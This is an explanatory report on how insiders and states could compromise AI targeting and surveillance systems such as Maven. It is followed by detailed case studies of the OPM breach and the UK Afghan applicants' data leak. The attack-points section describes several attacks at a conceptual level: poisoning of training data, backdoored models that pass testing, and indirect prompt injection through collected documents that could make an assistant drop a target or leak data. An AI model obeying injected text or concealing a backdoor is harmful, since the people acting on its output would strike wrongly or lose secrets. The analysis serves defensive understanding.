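# Insider and State Compromise of AI-Enabled Targeting and Surveillance Systems

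## How AI targeting and surveillance systems work and where they can be compromised

Armed forces, intelligence services and police use artificial intelligence (AI) to search through more data than their staff could review. A targeting system is software that gathers sensor and intelligence data, proposes targets and helps people choose and order strikes. A surveillance system is the set of data collectors, databases and analysis tools that a state or company uses to watch many people at once. Both kinds of system store sensitive records in one place, and people act on their output, sometimes with weapons. An intruder or a disloyal employee can therefore do harm by stealing the records or by causing the system's users to act on false information.

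The US military's Maven Smart System is probably the best documented targeting system in use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects much of what is publicly known about how it works. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then became the main industrial partner. Strictly, "Maven" is the whole programme, which also produces image-recognition models, and the Smart System is the platform on which users see the results, but officials often call both "Maven".

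The platform has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). CSIS credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which fell between January and September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't measure how many of the targets hit were the right ones.

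### From a camera to a strike

The first stage is collecting data. A drone might film a missile launcher at the edge of a wood, but data also comes from satellites, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, adds social media and data brokers, the companies that trade in personal records. AI is used because there is too much data for people to review. An executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

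The second stage, fusion, puts feeds with incompatible formats onto one map, so that the drone's video of the launcher appears beside a radar return from the same spot and the positions of friendly troops. The version of Maven that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was running in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the figure has since risen significantly. Analysts used to combine the data by hand, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

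The next step is detection, in which computer-vision models (programs trained to recognise things in images) search the video and draw a yellow box around whatever resembles a military object. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and only 30 percent in snow. Those figures are two years old and the models have improved since, but their detections can still be wrong, so someone has to check them.

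A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can then summarize many detections in a few paragraphs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help an analyst interpret what an enemy intends and draft possible responses. For the launcher, the output might be a note that similar vehicles have used the same woods before.

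The material these tools process matters for security. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, according to unpublished Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and to software tools. In a demonstration Palantir published in March 2026, another company's AI system detected objects, and language-model assistants then answered questions about those detections. A language model in Maven may therefore be processing a captured letter, a colleague's report or the output of another machine. The models can also be replaced. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Palantir first used Anthropic's Claude, and that users moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok after a contract dispute.

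A person should now decide whether the yellow box contains a launcher. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised this work in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, where much of the system was developed. Soldiers identified possible targets, located them, narrowed them down to the lawful ones, ranked those by priority and assigned them to firing units. The software sent each request up the chain of command for approval. About 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, which leaves less time to check each one.

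Once a commander accepts the launcher as a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same screen. Drones and satellites film the result, and the system can store an assessment of the damage. An error in that assessment can become an input to the next strike.

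Stanley has said that this sequence once ran across eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. The old arrangement was slow, but a false record had to pass through several people and a thief needed access to several systems. Putting everything on one platform probably weakens both accidental protections.

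### How a surveillance system differs

A surveillance system also starts with collection and fusion, but it differs in what it keeps and produces. Maven's record of the launcher loses most of its value once the launcher moves or is destroyed. A surveillance system holds records on a great many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything, and those records can stay useful for decades.

A surveillance system usually produces a match, a score or a dossier. A match links a new observation to an existing record, as when a roadside camera reads a number plate that is on a list of stolen cars. A score ranks how closely someone's records fit a pattern, such as the travel habits of known smugglers. A dossier combines many facts about one person. The file from a security clearance investigation, for example, can cover family, debts, foreign contacts and past employers. A false match can send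 police to the wrong address. A score can mislead even when every record behind it is true, because the pattern itself may be a poor guide.

AI reduces the work needed to compile dossiers on people. The Brennan Center describes how the US military can combine location records, social media posts and other data to reconstruct people's movements, associations and habits on a large scale. The military buys some of this data from commercial sources without court approval. The Center also warns that software can mistake satire for a real threat, and the error then stays in the person's file as if it were a finding.

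Targeting and surveillance systems also overlap in the data they use. If Maven draws on data brokers and social media, as the Brennan Center reports, then records that companies gathered for advertising can help identify a person of interest in a war. A theft from a shared source, or a false entry in it, can affect both kinds of system.

### Confidentiality, integrity and the people who break them

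A confidentiality failure happens when someone reads or copies data they should not have access to. For example, a spy might copy the list of targets that includes the launcher, leaving the list unchanged. An integrity failure happens when someone changes or falsifies data, a model or its output, so that users act on something wrong. If the spy changes the launcher's recorded position to that of a farmhouse, a pilot may bomb the farmhouse.

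Data theft and falsification call for different defences because reading and writing are usually separate permissions. A clerk with read-only access, for example, can leak every file without being able to falsify any. Once a file is stolen, nobody can take it back, and the people in it cannot change their fingerprints or family history. An administrator who notices a false record can correct it, but someone may already have acted on it.

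The simplest integrity failure is false live data, where wrong records or sensor readings reach a system in use but the model is unchanged. On the launcher's path, false data can enter at collection, through a decoy or a tampered sensor, or at fusion, through an old or altered database entry. Causing this failure requires no knowledge of AI, and it can happen by accident, as when a clerk forgets to update an address.

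*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar distinction for attacks on AI. According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attacks by whether the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity or privacy. Privacy corresponds roughly to confidentiality. Losing availability is serious in a war, but users can at least see that the system has stopped working, whereas they get no such signal when a database has been copied or a model is slightly wrong.

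An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether staff, contractor or supplier, who misuses it or causes harm by mistake. A state actor is a government service, or a group working for one. One case can involve both, because intelligence services recruit insiders. A foreign service that logs in with a stolen password also looks like an insider.

Maven has many potential insiders. More than 100,000 people have accounts, although Probasco describes a feature that limits what each user sees by role and clearance. At least 21 private software and AI companies helped build the system, and her interviewees thought the number might be as high as 70. Palantir's engineers worked beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad. That closeness was a large part of why the software improved so fast, so cutting it back for security would slow improvement.

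### Four points of attack

Attackers can compromise a model long before the drone takes off through data poisoning, which means putting false or manipulated material into the data from which the model learns. A computer-vision model learns from images that people have labelled. If an attacker poisoned those images, the model might fail at the detection step and draw no box around the launcher. How easily an outsider could poison the data depends on the model. The Pentagon cannot train on classified data in commercial data centres, Mazol said, so an attacker would need to get into a guarded facility or have inside help to reach those images. Language models learn largely from web text, books and code, and anyone can publish on the web. According to slides by Vassilev, lead author of the NIST taxonomy, an attacker may need to poison as little as about 0.001 percent of the data to cause failures.

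Poisoning is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary decline in a model's accuracy. In 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners issued *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems. ADMIN's trade-press summary, *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, lists the guidance's three areas of risk as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, in which the world gradually stops resembling the training data. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises encountered a mild form of drift when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. If a model's accuracy can halve in snow, a few extra misses caused by poisoned images would be easy to blame on the weather.

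A military that buys a finished model may never see the training data, so it takes on a related risk that the model contains a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until a chosen input, called the trigger, produces a hidden behaviour. Whoever trained the model could have built in the backdoor, and so could anyone who altered the model before delivery. Supplied models are used at the detection and summary stages, and when Maven takes in detections from another company's AI system, that company's model also becomes part of the targeting process.

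Testing offers limited protection against backdoors. The Maven programme hired a company, MORSE, to test algorithms continuously, and sometimes gave several computer-vision suppliers the same task. Operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. These checks are good at exposing a weak model, but a backdoored model can pass them because it performs well on every image without the trigger. Buyers therefore also want provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. Suppliers' secrecy can hinder this. The Brennan Center points out that the military struggles to inspect proprietary targeting algorithms for hidden biases, and an inspector looking for a backdoor would face the same difficulty.

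Stored dossiers are a much simpler target, because a thief can copy a database without understanding a model. In a surveillance system, the dossiers sit between fusion and output, so the thief gets scattered facts that the system has already joined. A targeting system has similar stores at its fusion stage, including the positions of friendly forces. Governments also keep dossiers on the people who run these systems, because those people need security clearances. A foreign service that steals the clearance files learns who works in intelligence, and which of them have debts or relatives abroad. This confidentiality failure can help the service recruit an insider who causes another. Theft alone is usually worth the effort, but an intruder who can also edit the files can cause an integrity failure.

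The newest way to compromise these systems is through the material that a language model processes. In prompt injection, the model follows text or images in that material as if they were instructions from its user. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material together as one input and cannot reliably tell which words to treat as instructions. The OECD's summary of the NIST taxonomy separates direct injection, which comes from the person typing, from indirect injection, which comes from a document or web page that the model processes. Indirect injection is more troubling for intelligence work because intelligence services deliberately collect what their adversaries write.

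Such text would enter the launcher's path at collection, or when an analyst uploads a document, and take effect at the summary stage. The analyst might then read a summary that leaves the launcher out. Vassilev's slides list wrong summaries among the integrity violations that make these systems untrustworthy, and show documents, databases and the web as the outside sources that feed the systems. If an assistant can also use software tools, confidentiality is at risk too, since injected text might lead it to send information to the wrong place. CSIS does not describe how Maven's assistants guard against injected text. That omission is unsurprising for a system that runs on classified networks, but it gives readers no grounds for assuming the assistants are protected.

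### What public evidence can show

Theft is much better documented in public than sabotage. Stolen files tend to surface for sale, in a prosecution or in a newspaper. Many governments must also warn people whose records they have lost, and legislators then ask how it happened. This has produced official reports and court papers that give dates and numbers of victims.

Most of the evidence on data poisoning and backdoored models comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt their own model and measure the effect. These experiments can show that an attack is possible and roughly how much access it takes, but not how often anyone has tried it on a military system. The experimental models are also often smaller than those in service, or are used without the testing and human review that surround a system like Maven.

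Outsiders cannot see classified incidents, and an agency that found a backdoor in a targeting model would have strong reasons to keep it secret, if only to avoid telling the attacker what had worked. The small number of publicly known sabotage cases is therefore equally consistent with sabotage being rare and with it going unnoticed or being kept secret. It does not show that these systems are secure or that undisclosed attacks have occurred.

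Even the account of Maven above has these limits, because it rests on officials' statements, interviews, and demonstrations and documents from the company that sells the software. Probasco deliberately left out details of how the system works because the military was still using it. The four points of attack are inferred from the published design, and real defences may block some of them and be weaker than expected at others. Thefts of dossiers are better documented, because the organisations that held the files have had to admit the losses and notify the people named in them.

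## The Office of Personnel Management breach of 2014 and 2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US federal government's human resources agency. At the time of the breach it also ran background checks for most other agencies, so it held files on millions of people who had applied for sensitive jobs. Intruders copied the records of 21.5 million people from its databases. The databases were not AI systems, but they held the clearance files of people who run targeting and surveillance systems.

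The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by staff of the committee's Republican majority. They spent a year conducting interviews and reviewing incident reports and internal documents, some of which the committee obtained only by subpoena. The committee's Democrats rejected the report, but the order of events is largely undisputed. Their published objections concern who was to blame and who discovered the breach.

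### Two intruders, one of them unseen

The earliest sign of an intruder dates from July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). OPM didn't know of it at the time; investigators inferred the date from malware they found in 2015. The next signs date from November 2013, when someone was looking for technical documents. Activity that investigators later tied to the theft of personal records began in December 2013. Krebs on Security (2016), a security journalist's news site, quotes the committee's majority staff as saying that how and when the attackers first got in is not entirely clear, which the staff blamed on OPM's poor visibility into its own network traffic.

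On March 20, 2014, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, US-CERT, warned OPM that data was leaving its network. This happened between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., according to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*. OPM decided to watch the intruder for about two months before acting, with help from the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Watching can reveal what a spy wants and which machines the spy controls, but it also lets the spy keep working. The intruder, whom the majority staff called Hacker X1, copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness told the committee that these documents would help an attacker understand how those systems fitted together.

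In May, OPM saw X1 install keystroke-logging software on several database administrators' computers. Jeff Wagner, who directed OPM's information security operations, told investigators that the danger by then was leaving the intruder in too long. Over a three-day weekend late that month, staff carried out a plan they called the "Big Bang". They reset administrators' accounts, replaced compromised ones and took infected systems offline.

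The plan removed X1. However, a second intruder, Hacker X2, had logged in on May 7 with credentials that OPM had issued to KeyPoint, a company that carried out background investigations for the agency. X2 then installed malware that provided another way in. OPM had watched X1 for two months but did not know about X2, so the Big Bang left X2's access in place.

The majority staff thought X1 and X2 were probably connected and possibly coordinated, because they had the same target, similar skill and similar timing. SecurityWeek adds that X2 may have used the manuals X1 took. This evidence is circumstantial, and two teams serving the same government could leave a similar pattern without working together.

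Federal News Network reports that the staff attributed the first intrusion to a group called Axiom and the second to one called Deep Panda because the malware and methods resembled earlier hacks publicly linked to those groups. Security companies have tied both groups to China. Firstpost's *US congressional probe finds that Office of Personnel Management hacks could have been prevented* reports that US intelligence officials also linked the Chinese government to both breaches, and that Beijing denied this. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, said the report itself did not attempt to name a country.

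### Three thefts in nine months

In June 2014, X2 reached servers that supported background investigations, and probably OPM's mainframe. X2 copied the background files in July and August. In December it moved from OPM's network into a Department of the Interior data centre that stored OPM's personnel records, and copied those records. X2 copied the fingerprints on or around March 26, 2015. All three thefts happened after the operation that OPM believed had cleared its network.

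In July 2014, after press reports about the first intrusion, OPM acknowledged that someone had taken material but did not disclose that it concerned the background investigation systems. The agency also said that no personal information had left the network. X2 was copying the background files that same summer.

Brendan Saulsbury, an engineer employed by a contractor in OPM's security operations centre, helped uncover the intrusion in April 2015. He told investigators that he had spotted a program posing as a McAfee antivirus file, even though OPM did not use McAfee. The program was communicating with a domain registered under the name Steve Rogers, the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America.

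OPM notified Congress about the personnel records on April 30, 2015, and about the background files on May 27. It told the public on June 4 and July 9. A person whose background file X2 copied in July 2014 waited about a year for the first public notice. The government did not finish sending the initial letters until December 2015.

### How the numbers fit together

The background files covered 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background check, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The personnel records covered 4.2 million current and former federal employees. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* lists about 3.6 million people in both groups, which leaves about 600,000 who appear only in the personnel records. Adding those 600,000 to the 21.5 million gives the commonly cited total of 22.1 million.

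The fingerprints don't add to that total, because they belonged to people already in the background files. In July 2015 OPM put the number of records with fingerprints at 1.1 million, according to Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015). The agency later raised it to 5.6 million, the figure in OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). OPM had already announced the results of its forensic investigation when it made this change, so its early account was far from complete.

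The official total of 21.5 million also leaves out many people, because it counts only those whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files. An applicant's parents, friends and references often appear by name and address only, and OPM offered them no free protection because such details are often public anyway. That reasoning works less well for espionage than for credit fraud, because the file also shows whom a particular official knows and trusts, which a phone directory doesn't show.

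### What a background file contains

How detailed a file is depends on the job. *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, describes three forms. Applicants for low-risk jobs fill in an eight-page form that covers their identity, five years of jobs and addresses, and recent drug use. An 11-page form for "positions of public trust" adds relatives, references, arrests, debts and foreign travel. Applicants for security clearances complete the 127-page SF-86, which asks about ten years of homes and jobs, foreign contacts, psychological treatment, problems caused by alcohol, court cases and finances.

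Investigators then add findings from interviews with relatives, colleagues, friends and neighbours, and may check credit and court records. A file can also include tax returns and polygraph results. OPM has confirmed that some of the stolen records contained interview findings. According to Christensen, OPM's July 2015 announcement did not make clear whether the thieves had also obtained material from other agencies.

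A clearance investigation tries, among other things, to find out whether someone could be bought or pressured, so its findings are also useful to a foreign intelligence service that wants to recruit that person. Suppose a file describes a satellite imagery analyst with two overdue loans and an old college friend who works for an import company in Shanghai. The job history shows that the analyst is worth approaching, the friend could provide an introduction, and the loans suggest that an offer of money might work.

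A spy could perhaps find each of these facts separately, but would first have to learn that the analyst existed. With the whole database, the spy can search for everyone who has a clearance, overdue loans and relatives in China. AI tools have since made this kind of search easier. Combined records can also reveal things that no single file contains. The Washington Times (2015), citing Politico, describes how Chinese agents could look for times when several people with NSA cover jobs were in the same place, and then guess what they were doing there.

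The files' value for blackmail is less clear. A person who has already told the government about a gambling debt has little to fear from a threat to reveal it to their employer, which is part of the reason the government asks. But spouses, neighbours and future employers may not know about the debt, and interview notes can include allegations that the person never disclosed. The fingerprints also put undercover staff at risk, because a border check could match a traveller's prints to a stolen file even if the passport carries a false name.

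### How a missing record can expose an officer

Intelligence officers abroad often pose as diplomats. State Department staff went through OPM's background checks, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran its own and stored the results separately. A thief with OPM's files could look for supposed diplomats who were missing from them and might therefore be CIA officers.

If a foreign intelligence service compared an embassy's list of 100 staff with the stolen files and found records for 95 of them, the other five might be CIA officers. Some of the five might be missing for other reasons, such as a background check before 2000, which the theft was less likely to cover. But the service would need to follow only five people instead of 100, and it could work out which were CIA officers by watching where they went and whom they met.

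CNNMoney (2015) reports that US intelligence officials considered CIA, NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency staff in China at risk of exposure. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the NSA, thought that clearance forms from the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency were probably accessible through OPM. If so, a stolen record could have exposed those two agencies' officers directly, whereas a CIA officer was exposed by having no record there.

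Brenner thought the CIA was right to keep its personnel files in a separate database. This probably did protect information about officers' debts, relatives and medical histories, which would have been a worse loss than their identities. But it could not hide their identities unless OPM also held convincing cover records for them.

### The failures behind the theft

The majority staff put weak authentication near the top of their list. At the time of the intrusion, 99 percent of users needed only a password to get into OPM's networks, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*. Federal rules had long required two-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity such as a smart card. With a second factor in place, X2 could not have logged in with KeyPoint's password alone, although the requirement would have been a weaker obstacle once X2 had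 installed a separate way in.

Poor logging made the intrusion harder to notice and impossible to reconstruct in full. OPM began recording traffic in and out of its main background investigation system only in March 2014, after the theft of the manuals. A committee staff member told Nextgov that the US would probably never know what the intruders had accessed over a period of about 17 months.

OPM's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had reported security weaknesses since 2005. In 2014 the inspector general called the growing number of OPM systems running without a valid security authorisation "alarming", according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*. OPM also kept old files accessible on its network. At a House Oversight Committee (2015) hearing in June, one speaker asked why the forms of people no longer under investigation were still online,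 and said, "If information isn't accessible on the network, it can't be hacked." Moving those files offline would have limited the damage even if every other defence had failed.

OPM also spent little on security. Government figures cited by House Oversight Committee staff show that it spent $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 fiscal year, or about 33 cents for each person in the background files. This was the least of the 24 agencies listed. The Department of Agriculture spent $83 million and the State Department $200 million. OPM had spent the same amount in each of the two previous years. These totals don't adjust for agency size, and The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* cites research which found that higher federal spending had failed to stem the rise in breaches.

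The committee called the breach "preventable" in its summary, and Chaffetz said it was "entirely preventable". In a passage of the report itself, the committee concluded more cautiously that basic controls and faster use of new security tools could have significantly delayed the theft, potentially prevented it or significantly reduced the damage. The cautious version is easier to defend, because a state-backed group that wanted these files badly enough would probably have looked for another way in. But the attempt would have taken longer and given OPM more chances to notice.

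### The Democrats' reply

Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, answered with a 21-page memo the day before the report came out and published it the next day. *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2016) summarises the memo's argument that the majority had neglected the role of contractors. It said that the intruder had used a contractor's credentials, that the same campaign had stolen data on federal employees from private companies, and that the government's contracts required too little security from those companies. The companies' record supports this criticism. Federal News Network reported separate breaches at two background-check companies, USIS and KeyPoint. The KeyPoint breach affected 48,000 federal employees.

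The Democrats also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, whose resignation Chaffetz had demanded at least five times. One point of dispute was who found the breach. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June 2015 that CyTech, a security company, discovered it while demonstrating a product at OPM. In a House Oversight Committee (2016) letter, Cummings presented evidence that OPM's own security team had found the malware on April 15 or 16, five or six days before CyTech's demonstration. The Democrats' version looks sound because this evidence includes a US-CERT report and an email that Wagner sent on April 17. Cummings also credited Seymour with bringing in the tool that identified the malware. Another company, Cylance, had made the tool, and the majority complained that OPM had been too slow to deploy it.

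The two parties' explanations of the breach are compatible. X2 got in with KeyPoint's stolen credentials, which were enough because OPM accepted a password without a second factor. Stricter contracts might have protected the password, and a second factor would have made it much less useful. In OPM's reply, Beth Cobert, who led the agency by 2016, disagreed with much of the majority report and said it did not fully reflect the agency's progress, including two-factor login for its users.

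The Democrats also pointed out that nobody in the intelligence community had detected the attackers, and that OPM caught them only with advanced tools. OPM, with its weak security, may therefore have been slow to notice an intruder that better-equipped services also missed.

### Documented costs and reported withdrawals

The best documented consequences are financial. OPM first bought identity protection for the 4.2 million people in the personnel records for about $20 million. It later signed two contracts with ID Experts, one worth $340 million and the other up to $416 million, according to Nextgov's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026). Together, the two contracts are worth as much as 100 times what OPM spent on cybersecurity in 2015. Congress had required ten years of coverage with up to $5 million of insurance per person. The Government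 Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, called that level of insurance "likely unnecessary".

Coverage ran to September 30, 2026. OPM decided not to extend it because the cost was high and there had been very few recent claims. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and House delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton introduced a bill for lifetime coverage. The bill was likely to be hard to pass, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers spring to save ID theft services for OPM breach victims*.

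Victims also sued. A 2022 settlement made $63 million available to people who could show financial hardship from the breach, but the government paid only $4.8 million, to just over 5,000 people, and the rest went back to the Treasury. The low payout suggests that the stolen data caused little provable fraud. It is a poor measure of the total harm, because a foreign intelligence service trying to recruit an analyst has no reason to commit fraud in the analyst's name, and credit monitoring would not detect its approach.

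The evidence that the breach damaged US intelligence is weaker. HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, a reprinted Washington Post story, cites current and former US officials who said that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The officials spoke anonymously and the CIA declined to comment, so the withdrawal is officially unconfirmed, though CNNMoney carried a similar account. The officials said that China might discover the officers' true employer, but did not say that it had.

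Any use of the files for recruitment or blackmail remains an inference. Senior officials described those as the likely aims of the theft but gave no example of a person China had approached using an OPM record. In July 2015, officials said they had no information suggesting misuse, according to DoD News' *OPM acts to protect federal workers, others from cyber threats*. But that was only months after the last theft, and a successful recruitment would be kept secret.

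### What officials say they cannot know

The majority staff wrote that missing logs mean the country will never know with complete certainty which documents the attackers took. They also concluded that it will never know with complete certainty how valuable the background files are as intelligence. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told senators in September 2015 that the intelligence agencies did not know specifically whose records the attackers had taken. He called the breach "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years".

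In ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, former CIA director Michael Hayden said that the stolen data would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off". A 25-year-old who applied for a clearance in 2014 could still be working in the 2050s. The dates of old jobs and foreign trips will be just as accurate then, although debts and friendships will have changed.

Krebs reported that a source in the intelligence community had asked him whether intruders who could copy the files unnoticed for so long might also have changed them, for instance by granting clearances to people they had already recruited. The hearings had mostly passed over this question. Such changes would compromise the integrity of the records as well as their confidentiality, and could put a foreign agent inside the government with genuine credentials. Separate permissions for reading and writing would normally make this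 harder, but X2 had obtained elevated access, and OPM's logs were too incomplete to show whether records had been changed. The published accounts describe only copying and present no evidence that X2 altered a record. Krebs wrote in September 2016 that he had still not heard a good answer.

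## The British leak of Afghan applicants' names in 2022

On February 22, 2022, an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the government. The spreadsheet held the names and contact details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, and in some cases details of their relatives. The Taliban had retaken Afghanistan six months earlier, and many of the applicants feared reprisals for working with British forces. Unlike the OPM breach, which involved an intruder, this leak was an insider's mistake, and the ministry did not discover it for 18 months.

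The applicants had used the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP) or an older scheme for interpreters. The government had opened ARAP in April 2021 for Afghans who had worked for or with it in exposed or meaningful roles.

### How the file left the ministry

John Healey, then defence secretary, told Parliament in his July 2025 *Oral Statement on Afghan data breach* that the official believed the file named 150 applicants. A spreadsheet can contain rows or whole sheets that are hidden from view. The full file had 33,345 lines, according to *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. A few entries also named members of Parliament, military officers and officials who had supported an application.

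The official had a legitimate reason to share data. Britain no longer had staff in Afghanistan or access to Afghan employment records, so it needed outsiders to help confirm who the applicants were. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, accepted that sharing data for this purpose carried "inherently some risk" and that the ministry had suitable policies. It did not fine the ministry for this leak.

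The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026), which followed a long inquiry into the leak and the government's response, was harsher. According to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary of the committee's evidence by the advocacy group AfghanEvac, the ministry had run ARAP on improvised spreadsheets. Government guidance from June 2021 already required staff to check spreadsheets for hidden rows, columns and tabs before sharing them. The ministry introduced a purpose-built casework system in May 2022, three months after the leak.

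The committee called the leak "a foreseeable systemic failure", according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary who set up ARAP, told the committee that someone must have ignored procedure, but the ministry said in written evidence that officials had been following agreed processes. The ministry's account is arguably worse, because it means the agreed processes allowed one person to email the whole list. The committee found no sign that the ministry had held any individual accountable.

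The ministry had also had a warning in September 2021, when ARAP staff sent emails that revealed applicants' email addresses to one another. The regulator later fined the ministry £350,000 for this. In August 2025 the ministry disclosed that the unit handling Afghan applications had recorded 49 data breaches in four years, seven of them serious enough to report to the regulator. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded in November 2025 that the ministry "fell below the standards that the public and Parliament should expect", according to EIN, an immigration law information service.

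### Discovery and two years of secrecy

The ministry learned of the leak on August 14, 2023, after an anonymous Facebook user posted details of ten people on the list and claimed to hold 33,000 lines of data. Two journalists and a woman known publicly as Person A, who helps Afghans with their applications, contacted the ministry about it. Person A told the Defence Committee that caseworkers in Pakistan had assured her there was "no cause for concern".

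The ministry asked Facebook to remove the posts and reported the leak to the police, who decided against a criminal investigation. It tried to warn applicants in Pakistan but did not contact most of the others, partly because a wider warning might have helped the list spread.

Ministers then asked the High Court for an injunction to stop the press from reporting the leak. On September 1 the judge went further and granted a super-injunction, an order that bans anyone from revealing that the order exists. The court accepted the ministry's assessment that the Taliban would very probably obtain the list if its loss became widely known. The High Court tried to end the order in May 2024, but the Court of Appeal restored it. According to The Independent, judges said in June 2024 that the leak affected between 80,000 and 100,000 people, counting relatives.

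Secrecy could protect people only while the Taliban did not have the list. It also prevented those people from taking precautions, such as changing a phone number or moving house. The ministry notified them on July 15, 2025, the day the court lifted the order. It estimated that its message reached 96 percent of them, but the message did not say which of their details had leaked or whether relatives were included. The Defence Committee thought a short period of secrecy might have been justified, but that the secrecy had lasted far too long.

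### The secret relocation scheme and its cost

While the order was in force, the government created the Afghanistan Response Route for people on the list who did not qualify for ARAP but whom the ministry judged to be at highest risk from the leak. Ministers approved a plan for about 200 applicants and their families in December 2023. By October 2024 the plan had grown to cover about 3,000 applicants, or 24,000 people including their families. The government closed the route to new offers in July 2025.

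By then the ministry had offered places to 1,531 applicants through the secret route, and it expected 7,355 people to come, including relatives. A further 3,185 applicants on the list qualified through ARAP anyway. The ministry had told 13,958 others, about three-quarters of the list, that they were ineligible. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) reports that the ministry later cut its estimate from 7,355 to 4,926, mainly because it had moved people to ARAP. Of these, 4,241 had arrived by the end of 2025. Reclassifying people saves little money because both schemes offer the same support.

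The ministry estimated that the secret route would cost about £850 million, of which it had spent around £400 million by July 2025. Legal costs had reached £2.5 million, and the cost of compensation was still unknown. The auditors had no confidence that the £850 million figure was complete or accurate. The ministry had not recorded the scheme's spending separately, an omission it said was necessary to comply with the court order.

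The ministry's estimate of £128,000 per person has another weakness. The ministry counted costs from 2023 onwards but divided them only among people expected to arrive from 2025, which would tend to make the figure too high. The larger sums in circulation cover more than the leak. The government expects to spend £5.7 billion on all its Afghan schemes between 2021 and 2033, mostly on people who would have qualified without the leak.

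### Rimmer's case that the list added little

Whether the secret route was worth its cost depends on how much danger the leak had created. In January 2025 the government asked Paul Rimmer, a retired deputy chief of defence intelligence, to reassess that danger. In *The Independent Policy Review*, Rimmer (2025) tried to estimate the "net additional risk", meaning how much more danger people faced with the list in circulation than they would have faced without it. He interviewed officials, UN staff, academics, activists and resettled Afghans, and read reports by human rights groups.

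Rimmer first considered whether the Taliban were still hunting people who had worked for the old government or foreign forces. They had certainly done so earlier. Human Rights Watch documented more than 100 killings or disappearances of former security personnel in four provinces between August and October 2021. The UN mission recorded 800 violations against former officials and security forces by June 2023, including torture and arbitrary arrest. The Afghan group Rawadari counted 91 killings in 2024, up from 83 the year before. But Rimmer judged that the numbers were well below those of 2021 and that the Taliban now cared more about people who threatened their rule. He found little evidence of an organised campaign of revenge.

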